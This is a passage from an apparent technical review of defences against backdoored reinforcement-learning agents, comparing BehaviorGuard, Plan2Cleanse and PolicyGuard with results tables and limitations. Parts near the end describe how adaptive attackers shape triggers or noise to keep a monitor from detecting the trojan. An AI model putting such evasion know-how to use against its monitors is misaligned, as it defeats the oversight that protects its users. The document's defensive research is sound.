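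Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard against TrojDRL in Atari, BACKDOORL in contests, and an attack on cooperating agents called MARNet. The table shows average scores for the games and winning rates for the rest:

| Task | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
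| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Cooperating team (QMIX algorithm) | 99.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% | 96.9% |

These recoveries are surprisingly good for such a crude fallback. While the guard is active, half of the actions still come from the trojaned policy, and the other half don't depend on what is happening in the game. Atari games are deterministic unless researchers add randomness, so a fixed list of actions might sometimes fit the game's timing. That would hardly explain the recoveries in the contests, where the opponent's moves vary. Yu and colleagues don't say how much of each episode contained the trigger, which would help show how much the guard had to correct.

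It is also unclear how the method can work in the contests, because the paper describes them as tasks with continuous actions but lists extending the guard to such actions as future work.

In the contests, the monitor detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false-alarm rate of 1% when it used an extra signal that tracks how quickly the distribution of scores is changing. Without that signal, it detected only 45% to 52%. Trojans made scores more spread out than usual for single agents but less spread out in contests, which may be why a test for large deviations was not enough.

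BehaviorGuard doesn't depend on rewards or on reconstructing a trigger, which seems to help against newer attacks. It recovered all of the lost performance against an attack that, like Q-Incept, keeps its rewards within the normal range, while SHINE recovered 72% and BIRD 64%. When the trigger was a patch that moved around the corners of the screen over four steps, BehaviorGuard recovered 98%, compared with 88% for SHINE and 74% for BIRD.

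The guard is also fast, as running 1,000 Atari episodes took 13.75 minutes without a defence and 16.22 minutes with one, after about 19 minutes of calibration. The more serious delay is the wait for five suspicious steps, which lets at least four harmful actions through. That may be acceptable in Breakout, but a trojan that opens a robot's gripper can do its harm in one action.

### Searching for the trigger, then planning around it

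In *Plan2Cleanse*, the defender takes the attacker's role in simulation before deployment and searches for moves that make the suspect agent fail. After deployment, the defence monitors for those moves and, when they appear, uses simulation to plan a different response.

Both stages use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and spends more simulations on the branches that have done best so far. In a contest, the first stage works like this:

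1. The search starts from a state in the simulator and follows the tree to a point where it can add a new move for the opponent.
2. With a set probability, it picks the new move at random from all possible moves. Otherwise, it picks one near the move that has harmed the agent most.
3. It simulates the following steps, with the suspect agent responding as usual, and adds up the agent's losses.
4. It passes the result back up the tree, so that each earlier move takes on the value of the worst outcome found after it.

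Suppose a move is a force between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. If 0.5 did the most damage, the next nearby attempt comes from the range between 0.3 and 1, where values are closer to 0.5 than to −0.8 or 0.1. As the search continues, it divides this range more finely.

The defender then replays the most damaging sequences and keeps those that reliably cause a failure, such as the humanoid falling over. The table shows how often the search found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. The mobile-network trojans differ in how readily they respond to their triggers:

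| Trojaned agent | Tree search | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Mobile network, responsive trojan | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Mobile network, moderately responsive | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Mobile network, rarely responsive | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search found no valid triggers in normal agents, which is good evidence that it doesn't just find moves that would beat any agent. The sequences it found for the humanoid were only about a third closer to the real trigger than ordinary sequences. That may be close enough, since the second stage only needs to recognise the rough region of a dangerous move.

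When the opponent's move falls in such a region, the planner runs many short simulations from the current state. One begins with the agent's own action and the others with slightly altered versions of it. After the first few steps, the trojaned policy chooses actions as usual in every simulation. The planner then takes the first action from the simulation with the highest return.

This takes a lot of computation. Each override in the two races takes 500 simulations of four steps, or 2,000 simulated steps, though a table of settings in the paper lists five steps, which would make it 2,500. At 10,000 simulated steps a second, 2,000 would take 0.2 seconds. The mobile-network controller needs only 50 simulated steps, which took an average of 26 milliseconds. The paper calls this well within the controller's time limit, but that limit ranges from 10 milliseconds to one second, so 26 milliseconds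 would be too slow for the fastest control loops.

The humanoid's winning rate under the trigger rose from 34.7% to 53.3%. A normal agent without the planner won 47.0% of the time, so part of the gain probably comes from planning ahead rather than from neutralising the trojan. A normal agent with the same planner would have been a useful comparison. In the four-legged race, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, less than the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining the agent. In the mobile network, the defence brought the data rate back to at least 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a normal controller.

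For Atari patches, the search divides the screen into 49 squares and fills in one at a time. If only one of the 49 changes the agent's action, that square gets a vote, and the square with the most votes is the suspected location of the trigger. When the patch appeared on a quarter of the steps, the average result in Pong rose from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 means winning every point. In Breakout the score rose from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 without the trigger. A larger patch of 5 by 5 pixels reduced the Pong result to 0.75.

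The planner does nothing about a trigger that the search missed. It also explores only actions close to the trojaned agent's own choice and looks only a few steps ahead, so it may miss a safe action that is very different or harm that comes later.

### What the defender must have

| Defence | What the defender needs | Fallback | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
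| Vyas and colleagues | The network's internal activity and clean episodes | None tested | No |
| PolicyGuard | 20,000 clean episodes | None | Yes |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities and clean runs | The usual action at that time step | No |
| Plan2Cleanse | A simulator that can start from the agent's current situation | A planned action | No |

Like projection, the first three defences need an environment where the trigger never appears, so a simulator with Daze built in would undermine them too. Yu and colleagues warn that BehaviorGuard may need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents or its policy changes.

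Plan2Cleanse doesn't need clean runs, but inside Daze's simulator its planner would conclude that obeying the trigger was the best move.

Even a simulator that nobody has tampered with may differ from the real world. The *Plan2Cleanse* paper argues that short simulations can tolerate moderate errors. It tests this by adding noise to the rewards, which hardly affected the search, but it doesn't test errors in the simulated physics. A real robot's planner would also need the position of every object before it could simulate the next step, and it would have to predict what other agents will do.

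Only Guo and Huang tested their monitor against attackers who knew about it. In one test, the attacker designed a patch for Breakout to keep the variance low. After the defender fitted a new model to the resulting agent, the AUC was 0.837, slightly below the usual 0.869. Guo and Huang think the patch worked against the original model but not the new one, and that the trojan's actions soon led to unfamiliar observations anyway.

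In the other test, the attacker created the target actions for two contests by adding noise to the agent's normal actions until their variance looked normal. The agent didn't learn the trojan until the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, and then its normal play got much worse and the variance rose. This result rules out one way of imitating normal behaviour. An attack like SILENT DRIFT, in which each movement is almost normal, would be a harder test.
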